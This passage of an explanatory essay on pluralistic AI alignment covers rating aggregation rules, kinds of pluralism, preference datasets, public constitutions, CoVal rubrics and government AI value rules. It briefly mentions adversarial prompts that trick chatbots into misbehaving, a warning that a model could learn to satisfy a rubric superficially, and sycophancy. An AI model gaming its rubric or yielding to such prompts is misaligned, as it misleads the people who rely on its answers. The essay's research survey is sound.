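Pairwise majority and the Borda count use only the order in which each person ranks the answers, so they don't require comparing one person's rating of 7 with another's. Averaging assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Choosing X over Y gives 55 people an answer they rate 2 points higher and 45 people an answer they rate 7 points lower. For X to be the better choice, a point would have to matter about 2.9 times as much to the majority as to the minority.

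A developer who chooses the best answer for the worst-off group doesn't need a point to be worth the same to everyone, but must assume that someone who gives a 0 is less satisfied than someone who gives a 7. This rule also ignores how many people are on each side, so one person who hates an answer could outweigh 99 who love it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In this example, Y still looks like the best choice because only a large error in comparing people's ratings would reverse the result, but many real cases will be closer.

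Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where people disagree. They tried this on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is a sensible precaution against dangerous answers, but, like the worst-off rule, it could count against any answer that a few people strongly dislike.

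### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer can also stop looking for a single winner. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent several conceptions of the good:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
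- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a religious or political tradition.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

A steerable assistant could give X to the 55 and Z to the 45, so everyone would get an answer they rate 10. A distributional one would give X 55% of the time and Z 45% of the time, whoever was asking. The 55 would then rate their answers 5.5 on average and the 45 would rate theirs 4.5, so both groups would be worse off than if the assistant always gave Y. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for predicting how a population would answer a survey, which is close to the use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. An Overton pluralist answer would explain the case for each choice, much as Y does.

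The main difficulty with Overton pluralism is deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A popular falsehood could meet that standard, and they acknowledge the danger of false balance. They suggest telling users how much support each answer has, though models at the time were bad at this.

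Two newer benchmarks measure how many views a model covers. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), OvertonBench relies on human judgments, while PluralEval extracts opinions from real crowd discussions and uses a model to check which of them an answer expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests should also check whether the views are defensible, and that the results depend on who proposed the views and who judged them.

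Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives a user may choose. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes, as when models overstated how offensive women would find a comment. Steering helps less when a person hasn't settled on a perspective. The student would have to tell the assistant whether she puts career or family first, which is much of what she is trying to work out.

Distributional pluralism requires a developer to choose which population's opinions the model should match. A global chatbot has no obvious population to match, and a model that matches any population will also express that population's harmful opinions. Training a model to be a good assistant may also make this kind of pluralism harder. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less well after such training.

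### Better records of how people differ

All of these approaches need evidence of what different people want. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their feedback in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. These links let researchers examine whose preferences a model has learned. The dataset concentrates on controversial subjects and includes samples that match the British and American censuses.

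However, only about 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in languages other than English. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so the dataset can't show how two people would judge the same answers.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the answers people choose between are also often too similar. If most raters would have been content with answer Y, but the assistant only ever writes X and Z, no aggregation rule can recover Y.

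The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the answers to express different values. For example, one might emphasise tradition and religion, another might emphasise reason and social change, and the third might balance the two. Other sets contrasted security with individual freedom. The fourth answer was an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model.

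People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards reason and individual freedom, and they matched only an estimated 41% of people's preferences. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, and some of those participants were presumably happy with the answers models already give.

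Developers usually generate each candidate answer separately, but Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then trained models to favour one value at a time. With the usual candidates, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the more varied candidates, the figure was about 70% to 90%. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a value easier to learn, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models, because a language model both picked the preferred answers and judged the results.

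Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice. The dataset records disagreement much better than PRISM does, but a developer still has to decide how to use it. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons will produce something close to a Borda count, however carefully Meta recruited the annotators.

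### Inclusion and safety

Developers may worry that training on a wider range of views would make a model less safe. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. They trained seven fairly small models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of combining the ratings.

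| What the researchers did with the ratings | Fall in the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views makes models safer.

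Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number, as a majority vote does. So the benefit may come from accounting for how strongly people object rather than from keeping each person's view separate. The poor result for unanimous ratings is unsurprising, since raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left little data to train on.

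Another limitation is that a language model, GPT-4o mini, measured toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a single score cannot show whether a model became safer by each group's standards. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 higher than models trained on women's. By this measure, including more men's ratings could make a model slightly less safe.

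The study did find a trade-off between aims. Training a model only to be less toxic lowered its toxicity score by 0.243, while training it to be emotionally aware as well lowered the score by 0.159. Training for both aims did not make the model significantly more emotionally aware than training it only to be less toxic.

### A constitution written by the public

People can help write the rules instead of rating answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution with one trained on a constitution from the public.

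The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online discussion tool. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted.

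To choose among the statements, the researchers calculated each one's "group-aware consensus":

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. A statement with 100% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.60 and would have missed the cut-off of about 0.72. If a rating of 7 or higher counts as agreement in the career-advice example, Y scores 1, while X and Z score 0.

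About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles described qualities to encourage, such as friendliness, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

The two models were otherwise trained identically, so differences between them should come from the constitutions. The public's model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful and harmless.

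However, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting the opinions of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people with strong political views may still want an impartial assistant. A model can therefore follow the public's rules while reflecting the public's opinions less closely.

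*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose will govern everyone. The consensus formula partly addresses this by requiring support in both opinion groups, but a principle can still pass over the objections of a smaller minority. Suppose a tenth of one group rejects a principle that would harm them, and 95% of everyone else agrees with it. The principle would score 0.81 and pass easily.

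The researchers also made important choices themselves. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and reworded the statements as instructions. Participants did not say how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the model had to resolve them. The study also did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

### Rubrics that record reasons

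A vote for a general principle such as "be impartial" gives a model little guidance on a particular question. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected people's reasons for preferring particular answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 sensitive questions. They also rated six suggested criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own.

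The result is a public rubric for each of 986 questions. The full version keeps an average of 15 criteria per question, including some that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps at most four popular criteria that are compatible with each other.

To test the rubrics, the researchers had 982 people, some of them new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the questions. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, while the group's combined ranking matched the rubrics on about 75% of pairs. The rubrics predicted the combined ranking better than individual preferences, as one would expect when people disagree.

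A rubric lets outsiders see which requirement they object to, whereas a reward model gives them only a score. One parent in the dataset wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short rubric requires an answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and also to keep a neutral tone and give no personal opinions. A religious parent could object to the first requirement, and critics with any view could ask how an answer can affirm that claim and stay neutral.

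Shortening a rubric can remove a minority's concern. The full rubric for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal included a request for relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary. The short version included neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short rubrics often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants.

The scoring rule for the full rubrics also gives more weight to common opinions. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 gets a weight of 16, while one that a single person writes and rates at 10 gets a weight of 10. Participants did not see criteria that others had added, so a good idea from one person could not gain wider support. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a model trained on the scores could learn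 to satisfy the checklist superficially.

People may also disagree about what counts as a good reason. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) considers how to judge whether a model had a principled reason for changing its answer. A strict judge might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a more permissive one would also accept lived experience or moral intuition. The two judges would then score the same conversation differently. The paper suggests reporting the difference.

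### Many centres of decision

So far, one organisation has always made the final choice. Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer to spread that choice among many overlapping bodies. They imagine an educational charity selling a set of values for homeschooling families, or an online community deciding how strict its assistant should be. Developers could also connect a general-purpose model to small models that each represent a particular community. In the career-advice example, each group could choose its own adviser, and everyone would get an answer they rate 10.

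Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few such arrangements have been tried on a large scale. Communities that adapt the same few models may also inherit the same leanings. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming these leanings takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, and a small charity is unlikely to collect that many.

The more serious difficulty is that communities contain minorities. If the student's parents choose the family's assistant, it may tell her to stay at home, whatever she wants. Laukkonen and colleagues say that people must be free to leave, but a teenager can't easily leave her family. Some decisions also bind everyone. If two patients need the last place on a hospital programme, advisers that each put their own patient first can't settle who gets it.

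### Fair procedures and fair results

A procedure is fair if it gives the people affected a proper chance to influence a decision, and a result is fair if it treats them acceptably, but neither guarantees the other. Even if the 100 raters were a perfectly representative panel with one vote each, a majority vote would still choose X, which 45 of them rate 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the loss of Pell Grant advice to the chatbot's customers being mostly rich, but a representative panel could also lead to that loss if most students did not need the grant. An employee who consulted nobody might have chosen better in both cases.

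Fair procedures still matter because people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about which results are fair. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory. People may accept a rule they dislike if nobody had an arbitrary advantage in choosing it.

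That is less convincing to a group that loses every time. A developer who looks only at the overall winner will miss the 45 zeros. Developers can protect such groups by checking each group's results separately, for example by reporting its ratings and rejecting any target it finds intolerable. Someone still has to decide which groups to check and what counts as intolerable.

Consulting people also differs from giving them control. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used feedback from the study that produced the rubrics. The company compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that people agreed with a model's reading of the document about 80% of the time. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected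 the rest. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the rejected proposals included ones on tailored political content and erotica.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final say, since participants had ranked answers to particular prompts and may not have considered wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But the company did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant, and they could not overrule it.

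*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) found that the projects it examined recorded what participants contributed, but that participants' authority over how others later used or revised the work was partial or unclear. It recommends treating decisions as provisional, giving public reasons for them, recording dissent and providing a way to reopen them.

Participation may not change a system very much, either. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports on a model tuned with community feedback about public spaces. In 2,100 comparisons with the original, people preferred the tuned version 33.3% of the time, preferred the original about 14% of the time, and had no preference 52.4% of the time. The feedback improved the model, but in most comparisons people did not prefer the tuned version.

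### Values set by governments

Governments can also set targets, and they have more power to enforce them. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", which the Communist Party defines, and has banned them from producing content such as calls to overthrow the state. Laukkonen and colleagues note that researchers have built benchmarks and collections of rules to help developers comply, so the official values have become evaluation data.

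In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favouring partisan views unless the user asks for them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a company that wants to maintain only one model may change it for everyone.

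A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and few people want a civil servant's AI assistant to campaign for a party. But somebody has to define neutrality. The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and people who think those ideas are part of treating citizens fairly will not find that choice neutral. Accuracy and neutrality can also conflict, since an accurate answer to a politically charged question may please one side much more than the other.

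Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue that the public should have a say in the values of AI that governments buy. They note that California offers its employees an assistant called Poppy, North Dakota's legislative staff use AI to summarise bills, and a Los Angeles court has adopted it for research and drafting. Citizens can ignore a chatbot they dislike, but they cannot take their case to a different court because they prefer its software. American voters can at least replace the officials who chose the standard for these systems, whereas Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out. However, elections do not fully protect people, because a majority can vote for a standard that serves a minority badly.

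The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates the quality of data and leaves the choice of target to developers. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, it requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for their intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases and state what they assume the data measure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

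Under such rules, a company that sells hiring software to the shop in the earlier example would have to ask whether managers' ratings are less accurate for disabled staff, and state what it assumes the ratings measure. Both requirements could expose a bad proxy like health spending. But the data rules would not determine whether a good employee is one who sells the most, stays the longest or treats customers best.
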